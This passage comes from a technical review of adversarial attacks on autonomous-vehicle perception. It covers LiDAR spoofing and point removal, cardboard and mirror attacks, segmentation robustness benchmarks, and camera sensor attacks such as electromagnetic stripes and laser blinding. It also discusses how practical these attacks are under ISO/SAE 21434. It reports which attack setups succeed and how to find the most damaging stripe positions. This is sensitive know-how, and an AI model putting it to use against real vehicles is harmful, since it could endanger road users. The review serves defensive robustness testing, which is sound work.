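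In the field test, Zhu and colleagues put three pieces of cardboard on stands near a parked car and drove a LiDAR-equipped car towards it, from 20 m away to 5 m. They attacked PointNet, the most vulnerable of the five networks. The table shows the share of the parked car's points that the attack relabelled.

| Set-up | Scans | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Cardboard, straight approach | 70 | 97.7% |
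| Cardboard, several directions | 210 | 96.0% |
| Cardboard shifted by up to 30 cm | 69 | 96.0% |
| Two traffic signs and a billboard | 65 | 95.8% |
| Another car driving beside the parked one | 76 | 72.3% |

In the straight approach, the car disappeared completely in 54 of the 70 scans, and 5 to 10 of its points remained in each of the others. (The paper's separate counts for near and far scans add up to 56.) The car disappeared in 94% of scans beyond 10 m, but in only 52% of those within 10 m. A vehicle travelling at 25 mph needs roughly 9 m to stop even under hard braking, so recognising the car only within 10 m may be too late.

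The claim of more than 90% success holds for hiding a car but not for changing the road, where the success rate was about 71% at every speed tested. The field results also seem unlikely to generalise. On SemanticKITTI, the success rate for hiding cars from PointNet was 83% when one set of positions had to work for 5 consecutive scans, but 55% when it had to work for 30. In the field, the cardboard did far better over 70 scans with fewer objects, probably because a single car in a car park is an easy target. The result with the passing car suggests how much ordinary traffic might weaken the attack.

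Later work attacked other tasks. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used cardboard at chosen positions to mislead software that predicts how other vehicles will move. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used mirrors. If a pulse travels 10 m to a mirror and then 6 m to a wall, the scanner records a point 16 m away in the direction of the mirror. A mirror can also deflect pulses so that a real object returns no echo. On a test vehicle, these effects led to false obstacles and emergency braking, but the study did not measure segmentation.

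### Laser spoofing and point removal

A spoofing attack sends the scanner false echoes. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), the earliest test on LiDAR perception, found that injecting points without optimising them created no obstacle in Baidu's Apollo driving software. Attackers have since gained much more control. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) cites attacks that alter 99% of the points in an 83° sector (about 7,000 points) or remove nearly all the points in an 80° sector. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), some removal attacks flood the scanner with false echoes, which turns the affected part of the scan into near-random noise.

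*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated both the injection of false points and the removal of real ones against nine object detectors, using driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset. The simulation follows individual rays, so a false point in front of a real surface hides that surface, and a false point behind everything else on its ray is discarded. For removal, it deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a sector around a real vehicle, a range based on rates measured in earlier physical tests.

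The table shows results for four of the detectors. Injection succeeds if the detector reports the fake vehicle, and removal succeeds if it misses the real one.

| Detector | Scans used at once | Clean score | Injection, 500–1,000 points | Removal, 20° sector | Removal, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
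| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The narrower sector does more damage because the simulation removes every point in it but leaves a tenth of the points in the wider one. Better detectors can often find a vehicle from the remaining points, but they are also more likely to mistake fake vehicles for real ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is due to a common training method that pastes vehicles from one scan into another, much as an injection attack does. Their evidence is indirect, and they have not confirmed the rankings with physical attacks.

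### What carries over to segmentation

Detection and segmentation networks receive the same points, so an attack that changes the scan changes the input to both. If it removes all of a vehicle's points, a segmentation network has nothing to label. But success rates measured on detectors don't apply to segmentation. In *ATLAS*, an injection counts as successful only if the predicted box overlaps the fake vehicle's box with an IoU of at least 0.7. A segmentation network might label every false point as "car" when the detector's box is slightly off, or label them all as vegetation when the detector is fooled.

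Attacks that remove points also need a different score, one that counts the deleted points as missed. Scoring only the remaining points could make the attack appear to have no effect. Suppose a scan has 900 road points and 100 car points, and an attack deletes all the car points. If the network labels the remaining points correctly, its accuracy on them is 100% and its road IoU is 1. Counting the deleted points as missed gives a car IoU of 0 and an mIoU of 0.5.

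No spoofing study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a segmentation score. Besides detection, recent work has focused on localisation, in which a vehicle works out its position from its scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), for example, raised the success rate of an attack on localisation from 23% to 87% by making the false points move.

Zhu and colleagues changed the labels of existing points they had not altered by adding at most 50 new ones, which is a reason to measure segmentation directly. Their added clusters could lie anywhere in a 45 m square, so it's unclear whether false points confined to one sector would have the same effect. A tester could check this in simulation by applying the ray rules from *ATLAS* to SemanticKITTI and scoring the unaltered points separately.

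## What the benchmarks cover

Before attacking a network, a tester can check whether it already has published scores. The largest collection is SemSegBench, the segmentation half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, released in May 2025. Its software checks for a stored result and runs the test only if there isn't one.

SemSegBench covers 76 models, four datasets, three attacks (PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD) and 15 common corruptions, with 2,052 evaluations. It counts each trained checkpoint as a model, so a design trained on three datasets counts three times. The published list has 29 combinations of architecture and backbone, the newest from April 2023. SemSegBench applies the attacks and corruptions to ADE20K, Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. The fourth dataset is apparently ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

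### Two worst-case scores

SemSegBench summarises each network with two numbers. The reliability measure (ReM) is the lowest mIoU under any of the three attacks, and the generalisation ability measure (GAM) is the lowest under any of the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{ReM} = \min_{a \,\in\, \text{attacks}} \mathrm{mIoU}_a, \qquad \mathrm{GAM}_s = \min_{c \,\in\, \text{corruptions}} \mathrm{mIoU}_{c,s}$$

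The severity s runs from 1 to 5, and the published scores use 3. Each attack is white-box and untargeted, with 20 steps. ReM is the lowest of the attacks' scores on the whole dataset. SEA, the stronger ensemble test, uses the most damaging attack for each image, which can lower the score further.

With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, almost every network's accuracy fell to nearly zero, so ReM can't rank them at that budget. Under l2 attacks the networks kept some accuracy, and those that scored higher on clean images also tended to score higher under attack. Large versions of SegFormer and InternImage did comparatively well.

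The l2 attacks were far smaller than the l-infinity ones. The stated budget is 64 with a step of 0.1, but if each step has length 0.1, 20 steps can't move the image by more than 2. The software's settings write 8/255 as 8, so the 64 probably means 64/255, or about 0.25, though some figure captions give 8/255 instead. On a 512 × 512 colour image, a budget of 0.25 is less than a hundredth of the l2 norm of a full l-infinity perturbation of 8/255. The l2 results therefore show that more accurate networks tend to do better when the attack is small enough to leave them some accuracy, not that segmentation networks resist l2 attacks better.

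A robustness ranking on one dataset is also a poor guide to the ranking on another. SemSegBench found that clean scores on ADE20K and Cityscapes correlate strongly, but scores under l2 attacks and corruptions correlate only weakly. The Cityscapes results are therefore the better basis for choosing a robust network for street scenes, even though the main analysis uses ADE20K.

### Can 20 steps stand for the worst case?

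At 8/255, a 20-step attack reduces the scores of most undefended networks to zero, so a longer attack can't do more damage. Any score clearly above zero is only an upper bound on a network's robustness.

The SemSegBench score for Mask2Former, a transformer design that predicts masks, is misleading. Under 20 steps of PGD, Mask2Former looked slightly more robust than the other networks, and the main text cites this as evidence that design matters more than size. But the score comes from PGD alone, because SegPGD and CosPGD need a loss for every pixel, which the Mask2Former software doesn't provide. In a second test on ADE20K, described in an appendix, Mask2Former fell to an mIoU of 0.35% after 40 steps with a budget of only 2/255, while a small SegFormer kept 3.8%. SemSegBench concludes there that Mask2Former is harder to attack rather than more robust. The design can supply a differentiable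 score for every pixel, so the two attacks are missing only because of the software.

The three attacks are also similar, since all of them follow the gradient of a cross-entropy loss and differ only in how they weight the pixels. A defence that masks its gradients could therefore weaken all three. Even without masking, different weightings find different weak pixels. Matyasko and colleagues combined several settings of their loss into one attack, which did more damage than the best single setting in all nine combinations of network and budget they tried. On a Cityscapes PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, for example, the combined attack reduced pixel accuracy to 2.0% at a budget of 1/255, compared with 4.1% for the best single setting.

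SemSegBench defends the 20-step limit partly by arguing that it compares networks with one another and doesn't need exact worst-case scores. Some data from Matyasko and colleagues support this. They ran six attacks on two adversarially trained ADE20K networks, a UPerNet and a transformer called Segmenter. At each budget, the two networks ranked in the same order under all six attacks, but that order changed with the budget. Under TsallisPGD, UPerNet led 18.9% to 16.5% at 4/255, but Segmenter led 7.6% to 7.1% at 8/255 and 2.0% to 0.8% at 12/255. These attacks ran for 300 steps, so the results don't show that 20 would be enough.

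In other cases the ranking depends on the attack. DDC-AT, for example, lost its lead over a network trained only on attacked images when both were tested with a stronger attack. A published ranking is most useful when it holds at several budgets and under several losses, but SemSegBench has only one budget for each norm.

### The appendix on defended networks

The 76 models were trained normally. SemSegBench covers adversarially trained networks in a separate table, copied from earlier papers. In that table, a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT on PASCAL VOC scores 23.0% mIoU after ten steps of CosPGD, compared with 0.1% for an undefended PSPNet. That score is not evidence of robustness, because DDC-AT failed the stronger tests. The table's other main entry is a UPerNet trained with PIR-AT.

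The table also contains errors. It lists the UPerNet at 79.5% mIoU under a version of SegPGD, which is higher than its clean mIoU of 75.2%. The mIoU and accuracy values in that row are almost certainly swapped, which would make the mIoU 48.6%. The accuracy column is labeled "mean class accuracy", but the UPerNet's clean value of 92.7% is its pixel accuracy. The original papers are a safer source for citing these numbers.

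### Damage to one region

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues, whose benchmark appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2026, damage only part of each image and score the damaged and undamaged parts separately:

$$A_M = \frac{\text{correct pixels inside the damaged region}}{\text{all pixels inside it}}, \qquad A_{\overline{M}} = \frac{\text{correct pixels outside it}}{\text{all pixels outside it}}$$

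The first score shows whether the network can use intact surroundings to label a damaged area. The second shows how far errors spread.

The benchmark covers 14 networks, all tested on Cityscapes. Its test for natural damage divides each image into squares of 256 × 256 pixels and corrupts each square with probability 0.5. The table gives some results at severity 3. Accuracies are in per cent, with the figure for the damaged squares before the slash and the figure for the rest of the image after it.

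| Network | Clean | Brightness | Snow | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 70.2 / 79.1 | 27.9 / 75.4 | 60.2 / 79.1 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet | 80.6 | 71.7 / 75.7 | 29.2 / 68.4 | 40.3 / 67.6 |
| BiSeNet, ResNet101 | 82.3 | 63.7 / 77.3 | 20.8 / 68.2 | 35.8 / 74.3 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 60.5 / 74.5 | 14.6 / 63.6 | 35.3 / 70.9 |

The clean scores look too low for pixel accuracy, which is usually about 95% for such networks on Cityscapes. They are probably averages over classes, although the formulas don't show this.

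Inside the damaged squares, SegFormer does better than DeepLabV3 only for noise, while DeepLabV3 does slightly better for brightness and snow. Outside the squares, SegFormer scores higher in every case. At the highest noise level, it scores 77.7% there, compared with 58.1% for DeepLabV3.

For the adversarial test, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues perturb a square at the centre of the image, 100 or 200 pixels wide, and score only the pixels outside it. They limit the perturbation to an l-infinity norm of 16/255 or 32/255, so it is much fainter than a poster. They run a 50-step attack, then further attacks that each target only the pixels that are still correct. Three attacks on the smaller square at 16/255 reduced accuracy from 73% to 25% in their transformer example. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone was far more robust.

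The score counts a pixel as wrong if any of the attacks changed its label. If the first attack flips pixels 1 to 6 out of ten and the second flips pixels 5 to 9, the combined score is 10%, but neither attacked image scores below 40%. For the SegFormers, with the larger square at 16/255, one attack removed about 60% of the original accuracy and five combined removed about 95%. The 60% measures damage to a single attacked image, while the 95% means that nearly every pixel is vulnerable to some perturbation in the square, though one perturbation may not be able to flip them all.

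### Why the two kinds of network fail differently

When noise corrupts some squares of an image, self-attention lets the network use information from intact ones. Random noise rarely pushes distant labels towards a particular wrong class, but an attacker can design a perturbation that does, and self-attention then spreads its effect across the scene. A convolutional network with a smaller effective receptive field has less context for labelling a noisy square, but an attack on one square also affects less of the scene.

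The position of the attack matters less for SegFormer, as expected from this explanation. Moving the square from the centre to the bottom left corner barely weakened the attack on SegFormer, but it changed the relative loss of accuracy by five or six percentage points on PSPNet and BiSeNet with a ResNet101 backbone.

The benchmark includes only two transformers, SegFormer-B0 and B1, which are the smallest versions of one design, so its results don't show that all transformers fail this way. PSPNet, a convolutional network, also lost a lot of accuracy to the larger square, as it had in the patch tests. How widely a network mixes information probably predicts this failure better than whether it is a transformer.

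Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also averaged the class probabilities of a SegFormer and a convolutional network, and attacked the combination directly. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the combination kept most of the convolutional network's resistance to attack and lost less accuracy to noise. Their formula and description assign the larger weight to different networks, so a developer would have to try both weightings.

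### Synthetic corruptions and real weather

Common corruptions can be applied to existing labelled images, so testing with them requires no new images or labels. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained on Cityscapes on both corrupted Cityscapes images and ACDC to find out how well the corruptions predict performance in real weather (*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*). They used severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

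| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score across networks that the other score accounts for. The mean score over all corruptions accounts for about 58% of the variation in ACDC scores, but the synthetic fog score accounts for only 12% of the variation in real fog scores. Brightness scores predict night scores poorly, as expected, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

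Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. That is reasonable for a rough ranking of networks, but not for fog or darkness. A correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so a network could do well on synthetic snow and still be unsafe in a real snowstorm.

### Why a corruption score doesn't predict resistance to attack

A corruption is blind to the network's weaknesses, whereas an attack searches for them. Take the gap between the true class's score and the next highest score at one pixel, and let g be the gradient of that gap with respect to the d input values. For a small change δ with l2 norm ρ, the typical and the largest effects on the gap are about

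$$|g\cdot\delta|_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{\rho\,\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad |g\cdot\delta|_{\text{attack}} = \rho\,\|g\|_2$$

A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 values, so if the network were linear, the attack would be about 887 times as effective as random noise of the same size. Real networks aren't linear over large changes, so the exact factor doesn't apply to them, but the gap is still large. Gaussian noise at severity 3 in the standard code has a standard deviation of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives an l2 norm of roughly 160 for a 512 × 512 image. CosPGD ruined DeepLabV3's output on PASCAL VOC with an l2 norm of 0.5.

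Two networks can therefore have equal scores under noise but very different gradients. SemSegBench is inconsistent about how strongly robustness to corruptions correlates with robustness to attacks. In its summary table, it calls the correlation strong except under l-infinity attacks. In its analysis, it calls the correlation "positive, but not strong", and in its appendix it reports a lack of high correlation even under l2 attacks. The plots compare networks that differ in overall quality, which probably explains part of any correlation. At 8/255 there is no correlation, because all the networks score close to zero under attack, whatever their corruption scores.

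### Test sets for patches

CARLA-GeAR is an open tool that uses the CARLA simulator to generate test sets for patches. *CARLA-GEAR*, by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, describes two situations. In one, the patch is on a roadside billboard, and the tool places the camera car at random positions within set limits, along with other vehicles and pedestrians. In the other, the patch is on the back of a truck in front of the car. The tool saves each image with its label map in the Cityscapes format, so testers can use existing scoring code. It covers object detection and distance estimation as well as segmentation.

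The tool can also render the same scenes without a patch as a control, and it records the camera and billboard positions required for the same group's scene-specific attack. Nesti and colleagues used the data to compare methods that detect or mask patches, and found that results can differ between scenes.

The patches in the ready-made datasets come from white-box attacks on particular networks and may not transfer, so a new network could score well simply because the patches were made for other networks. To test a new network, the tester needs to make a new patch for it and render the scenes again.

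*AdvScene* (2026) points out that people build the geometry and textures of simulated streets by hand, so the scenes may not match any real place where a car will drive. It lists two collections that are closer to real streets. REAP inserts patches into real driving photographs and adjusts the patches for angle and lighting. APRICOT has more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches, but Nesti and colleagues note that it works only for object detection, contains no patch-free images, and includes patches that fail because they are bent or seen from an extreme angle.

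### Which attacks have a benchmark

The table lists public benchmarks that a tester could reuse for segmentation, as of December 2026. Where none seems to exist, it gives the closest published comparison.

| Attack | Segmentation benchmark | Closest other test |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | SemSegBench; SEA | – |
| Universal or black-box | None found | Separate studies of DLA, SegPAR and SegTrans |
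| Patch in file | Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues, for faint local perturbations only | REAP, for road-sign detection |
| Patch in simulator | CARLA-GeAR | – |
| Printed patch | None found | APRICOT, for object detection |
| Camera sensor | None found | Simulated electromagnetic stripes, scored on drivable area; *AD²* |
| LiDAR | LiDAR-SHIELD, for changes to stored range images | *ATLAS*, for simulated spoofing of object detectors |
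| Backdoor | None found | Brosch and Maag's comparison of eight attacks |

*AD²* (2026) is the most recent attempt at a shared test for camera attacks. It digitally imitates three published attacks, including one that uses sound and one that uses electromagnetic injection, in three-camera video from a simulated self-driving car. The dataset tests whether a detector trained on one route can identify which attack is present on another. It has no segmentation scores.

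A filled cell can mean only partial coverage. The patch benchmark for image files limits how far each pixel may change, so it doesn't cover a poster in arbitrary colours. The LiDAR entry doesn't test whether a laser could produce the altered scan.

### What standards and law require

Neither the main vehicle security standard nor the EU's AI law prescribes any of these benchmarks. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, requires manufacturers to identify threats, rate the harm and feasibility of each attack, and decide how to treat the risk. It suggests general methods such as penetration testing but sets no test for neural networks, so manufacturers have to decide whether to include a printed patch or an injected stripe in the analysis. Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more specific and requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where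 appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It sets no perturbation budget, score or test method, but directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The article does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle approval law, but the Commission must take the same requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law. For AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from August 2027, so they do not yet bind manufacturers as of December 2026.

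## Why attacks on sensors are studied less

Researchers have published dozens of attacks that fool segmentation networks by changing image files. Security researchers also attack cameras and laser scanners often, but they usually measure the effect on other tasks, such as object detection and face recognition. Only Liao and colleagues seem to have reported a semantic segmentation score for an attack on the camera itself, using simulated electromagnetic stripes.

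### What the surveys count

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 papers on attacks against vehicle perception. Of these, 17 concern cameras, 17 LiDAR, 7 radar and 7 systems that combine sensors. The review classifies about 20 of the 48 as signal spoofing, which uses light, sound or radio waves to create false readings. Sensor attacks are therefore common in research on vehicle perception.

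Segmentation is a much rarer target. Khan and colleagues list 17 papers under object detection, tracking and classification, but only 5 under semantic segmentation. Even 5 may be an overcount, because only two of the titles mention segmentation and one names object detection instead. None of the five is about cameras, and none uses signal spoofing. The attackers either place objects in the scene, as Zhu and colleagues did with cardboard, or poison the training data.

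Other surveys don't give segmentation its own category. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) collected 69 papers and found that image recognition and object detection were the most common targets. They include segmentation under object detection because they consider the two tasks similar, so they give no separate count for it. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe the challenges for vehicle vision as object detection, classification and prediction. Their opening examples are missed pedestrians, misread signs and false lane lines.

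Kühr and colleagues sorted 42 security papers by the layer of the camera pipeline they concern. The sensor layer had the most papers, with 15, followed by the physical world with 14, the software that uses the picture with 8, and image processing with 5. They counted three papers on blinding cameras with light as physical-world attacks, but these could reasonably count as sensor attacks, which would bring the sensor total to 18.

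These counts can't show whether researchers study attacks on sensors less than attacks on image files, because Kühr and colleagues left out most ordinary digital attacks. They selected papers on attacks that exploit the camera pipeline or apply to autonomous vehicles, and excluded more abstract work on fooling neural networks. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) similarly limited the 53 papers in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, excluding attacks on image files unless the paper justified why the attack was feasible against a vehicle.

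The review by Kühr and colleagues shows what sensor researchers test. Of its 15 sensor papers, four mention face recognition in their titles, one mentions traffic lights and one lane detection. Another is about eavesdropping through phone cameras. None of the 42 titles mentions segmentation, but some of the papers may still include a segmentation test. The rolling-shutter study by Köhler and colleagues and the study of image processors by Phan and colleagues don't report a segmentation score.

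The evidence suggests that researchers study attacks on cameras but seldom measure how those attacks affect segmentation networks.

### Possible reasons

Segmentation researchers mostly attack image files, and researchers who attack sensors mostly test other tasks. These two choices may need separate explanations. Expensive equipment, for example, may keep segmentation researchers from attacking cameras, but it does not explain why researchers who already have the equipment choose other tasks, since they could run a segmentation network on the same pictures.

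The table separates reasons that the surveys or experimenters document from those that are only inferences.

| Possible reason | Evidence | Could explain why segmentation researchers avoid sensors | Could explain why sensor researchers avoid segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly equipment and slow recording | Documented | Yes | No |
| Little access to raw images | Documented | Yes | No |
| No public attacked images | Documented for electromagnetic attacks | Yes | No |
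| Secret image processing blocks gradients | Secrecy documented, effect inferred | Yes | No |
| No common scale like ε | Problem documented, effect inferred | Yes | No |
| Rules on radio and laser emissions | Inferred | Yes | No |
| Separate research communities | Documented for related topics | Yes | Yes |
| Attacked images need label maps | Inferred | Yes | Yes |
| Detectors have a simpler measure of success | Inferred | No | Yes |

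#### Equipment, data and access

The best-supported reasons are practical. Zhang and colleagues, who built the simulator for electromagnetic stripes, explain that real experiments need special hardware, access to the target devices and a controlled environment. They took an average of 96 seconds to record each attacked image. At that rate, recording the 500 Cityscapes validation images would take more than 13 hours for a single attack setting. They found no public dataset of attacked images, so they recorded their own.

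According to the risk table of Kühr and colleagues, nine of the 15 sensor attacks used purpose-built equipment. Raw images can also be hard to get, because finished devices often restrict access to the connections inside the camera. Nine of the 15 sensor papers used phone cameras, which are easy to obtain but differ from vehicle cameras.

Outdoor tests are harder still. Khan and colleagues found real-world tests in only 15 of the 48 papers they reviewed. They attribute the lack of outdoor tests, and of attacks on several sensors at once, to the cost of closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars, and to driving simulators that can't imitate attacks realistically. It is plausible that the same obstacles hold back work on segmentation, but this is an inference.

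#### Gradients, scales and rules

Kühr and colleagues found no security research aimed specifically at the processing steps on the sensor chip itself. The secrecy of image signal processors is a weak explanation for the shortage of sensor attacks in general. Secrecy prevents attackers from computing gradients through a processor, but Phan and colleagues got around this by imitating each processor, and blinding a camera or adding stripes to its images requires no gradients.

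The lack of a common scale probably matters more. Two digital attacks at 8/255 from different laboratories are easy to compare. Zhang and colleagues describe one electromagnetic attack by its frequency, power, duration, distance and angle, and its effect also depends on the camera. Kühr and colleagues found that the attacks they reviewed rest on different assumptions about the attacker, which makes risks hard to compare. Wang and colleagues call for a uniform test of physical attacks, and Gupta and Passerone propose shared datasets, metrics and procedures as future work. None of these papers shows that researchers avoid sensor attacks for this reason.

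Legal limits on radio interference and strong lasers may also discourage experiments. Khan and colleagues cite safety regulations as one reason researchers seldom test attacks physically, but do not discuss radio or laser law. Such rules alone are unlikely to explain much, because researchers can avoid many of the problems by using a shielded room or a weak light source on a laboratory bench.

#### Communities, measures and labels

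Researchers who attack sensors and those who attack segmentation networks tend to publish in different places. Of the 17 camera papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 13 appeared at security conferences, while the main digital attacks on segmentation, such as SegPGD and CosPGD, appeared at computer vision and machine learning conferences. Khan and colleagues write that a specialist in LiDAR spoofing may lack the expertise to attack a camera at the same time, and that a machine learning researcher may not know whether hardware could produce a given pattern. Kühr and colleagues found a similar divide between security researchers and those who make cameras robust to weather and noise.

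Shen and colleagues found that security researchers working on autonomous driving release little of their code. A segmentation researcher may therefore have to rebuild an attack before testing it.

The result of an attack on a detector is also easy to describe, because a car either disappears from the output or it doesn't. A segmentation network may lose half of the car's pixels, and the tester has to decide whether that counts as a successful attack. The attack goals that Khan and colleagues define include making a traffic sign disappear, creating a false one and shifting a tracked object's box, but none describes a damaged label map. This focus on objects is more habit than necessity, since Metzen and colleagues had a suitable measure for segmentation in 2017, the share of pedestrian pixels that an attack hides.

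Labels are a more practical problem, because someone who photographs a new street under attack needs the true class of every pixel, and the lost rows may have shifted part of the picture. Zhang and colleagues avoided new scenes by photographing existing pictures on a monitor, but they still had to correct automatically generated boxes and outlines by hand. For a still scene, a tester could instead compare the network's output on the attacked photograph with its output on a clean one, as Nakka and Salzmann did for digital attacks.

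The practical obstacles seem enough to explain why segmentation researchers prefer to attack image files, but not why researchers who already have attacked images don't test segmentation on them. This is most likely because the two groups work in separate communities and detection scores are convenient, though nobody appears to have asked the researchers.

### Does a white-box attack already cover the worst case?

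One argument for concentrating on attacks that edit image files is that a white-box attacker can set every pixel exactly, while a sensor attacker has much coarser control. A network that withstands the stronger attack should therefore withstand the weaker one.

This holds only if the sensor attack stays within the budget that the tester used. A colour stripe can easily exceed it. Take the green surface from the row-loss example, with red 80, green 140 and blue 60. Inside a stripe, the camera records roughly 140, 70 and 140, so the three values change by 60, 70 and 80 steps, compared with the usual limit of 8. If the stripe covers a tenth of a full-size Cityscapes image of that colour, its l2 norm is

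$$\frac{\sqrt{209{,}715 \times (60^2+70^2+80^2)}}{255} \approx 219$$

A perturbation that changes every pixel value in the image by 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 79. Blinding the camera can produce a larger norm, because it drives pixels to their maximum value regardless of what they showed before.

The argument is partly right for an undefended network. White-box attacks at 8/255 already reduce its score to nearly zero, so a sensor attack can't lower it much further. But that result doesn't show whether an attacker who can only add stripes would do serious damage. If a network was trained to withstand 8/255, its white-box score doesn't reliably indicate either robustness or vulnerability to stripes or blinding.

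Raising the budget to 80/255 would include the example stripe, but it would also allow perturbations that destroy the output of any current network. Even the adversarially trained UPerNet scored only 5.5% mIoU on PASCAL VOC at 12/255.

A better limit would be based on how the attack works. For electromagnetic stripes, the tester could fix the number of lost rows and search for the most damaging positions. If two rows are lost, a 1,024-row image has 523,776 possible pairs. Zhang and colleagues needed 0.49 seconds to simulate each attacked image, so simulating every pair would take about three days per image. Considering only every sixteenth row leaves 2,016 pairs, which would take about 16 minutes, plus the time to run the network. The number of lost rows would serve much the same purpose as ε, and the search would give a worst case, which random stripes can't.

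### Are sensor attacks too difficult to matter?

Another argument is that many sensor attacks require an expert with special equipment close to the camera. The ratings by Kühr and colleagues partly support this. In their table, 8 of the 15 sensor attacks have a tested range of less than a metre, and 4 of those less than 10 cm.

They based their ratings on ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle security standard. The standard lets users choose how to calculate the risk, so the exact numbers are their own. They rate the impact I from 1 (negligible) to 4 (severe) and the feasibility F from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). Their published risk matrix corresponds to

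$$R = \max\!\left(1,\; \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{5\,I\,F}{16}\right)\right)$$

with halves rounded up. Feasibility depends on a sum of points for expertise, knowledge of the system, access and equipment, where more points mean a harder attack. Up to 13 points gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and anything above that very low.

The next table counts the 38 papers that contain an attack. The other four papers in the review propose only defences.

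| Layer | Low risk (1–2) | Medium risk (3) | High risk (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Sensor | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Image processing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Application software | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Sensor attacks are rated high-risk about as often as attacks that place or project something in the scene. The sensor attack with the highest rating, 5, blinds the camera with infrared light. Two sound-based attacks have the lowest rating, 1, because they worked only at very short range.

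On the same scale, the standard digital attack is much less feasible. To run PGD on the images stored inside a car, an attacker needs white-box knowledge, which adds 11 points, and access to the images, which adds another 10. The total is therefore 21 before counting any expertise or equipment. That makes feasibility low at best, and even a severe impact gives a risk of only 3. If the attack needs an expert, the total rises to 27 and the risk falls to 1.

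By contrast, the rolling-shutter attack by Köhler and colleagues needs no knowledge of the network. It scores 4 points for equipment and 1 for a range of up to 10 m. Even if it needed several experts, which would add the maximum of 8 points for expertise, its total of 13 would still mean high feasibility. With a major impact, its risk is 4. Practical difficulty is therefore a poor reason to study PGD instead, although PGD remains useful for finding weaknesses.

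For their ratings, Kühr and colleagues used the distance tested in each paper, which may be shorter than the greatest distance at which the attack works. They left out the time needed to prepare an attack, and they judged the impact on safety and vehicle operation instead of measuring it. An attack on face recognition can therefore receive a vehicle risk rating even if nobody has tested it on a vehicle. The ratings are useful for choosing what to test next, but not for predicting how much mIoU a segmentation network would lose.

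### Has the measured harm been small?

In tests by Liao and colleagues, simulated stripes lowered drivable-area scores by at most about 14%, but lowered detection scores by up to about two-thirds. Someone with a limited budget might therefore reasonably test detectors first.

However, that is one study of an easy two-class task, and it didn't search for damaging stripe positions. Instance segmentation networks lost much more in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues. SOLOv2 lost 49% of its mask score, nearly as much as Mask R-CNN, although RTMDet lost far less. Mask R-CNN also lost 51% of its detection score.

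These scores also leave the question open for semantic segmentation, because Mask R-CNN has to detect an object before it can outline it, so a missed detection lowers both scores. But they suggest that the small loss on drivable area may reflect the task more than any general resistance of networks that label pixels, which makes that loss a weak reason to leave segmentation out.

### Cheaper tests

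Simulation makes testing much faster. The simulator of Zhang and colleagues needs about half a second per picture, compared with 96 seconds for each real one, so the 500 Cityscapes validation images would take about four minutes. Simulation can also supply the raw images that public datasets usually lack. Zhang and colleagues used a neural network to convert finished colour pictures back to raw form before deleting rows.

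Converting the raw pictures back to colour gave images with a similarity of more than 0.99 to the originals, so little is lost in the round trip. But the intermediate raw values may still differ from those the original camera recorded, and the colour of a simulated stripe depends on those values.

For physical experiments, Kühr and colleagues built an open testbed from a Raspberry Pi and a small camera, with hardware costing about $70. It saves the same exposure before and after the image signal processor, so a tester can see where in the pipeline a disturbance grows or shrinks. The testbed comes with an object detector, but the files use standard formats, so a tester could replace it with a segmentation network.

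Kühr and colleagues shone a laser into a camera from just below a stop sign 10 m away, and the detector missed the sign. When they switched on high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, the detector found the sign again with a confidence of 0.99. In both images taken under the laser, it also mistook a building for a train. The demonstration covered only one scene, and HDR is not a general defence, because the FLASH attack by Domeke and colleagues exploits the way HDR combines exposures. Testers therefore need to try the same camera setting against several attacks.

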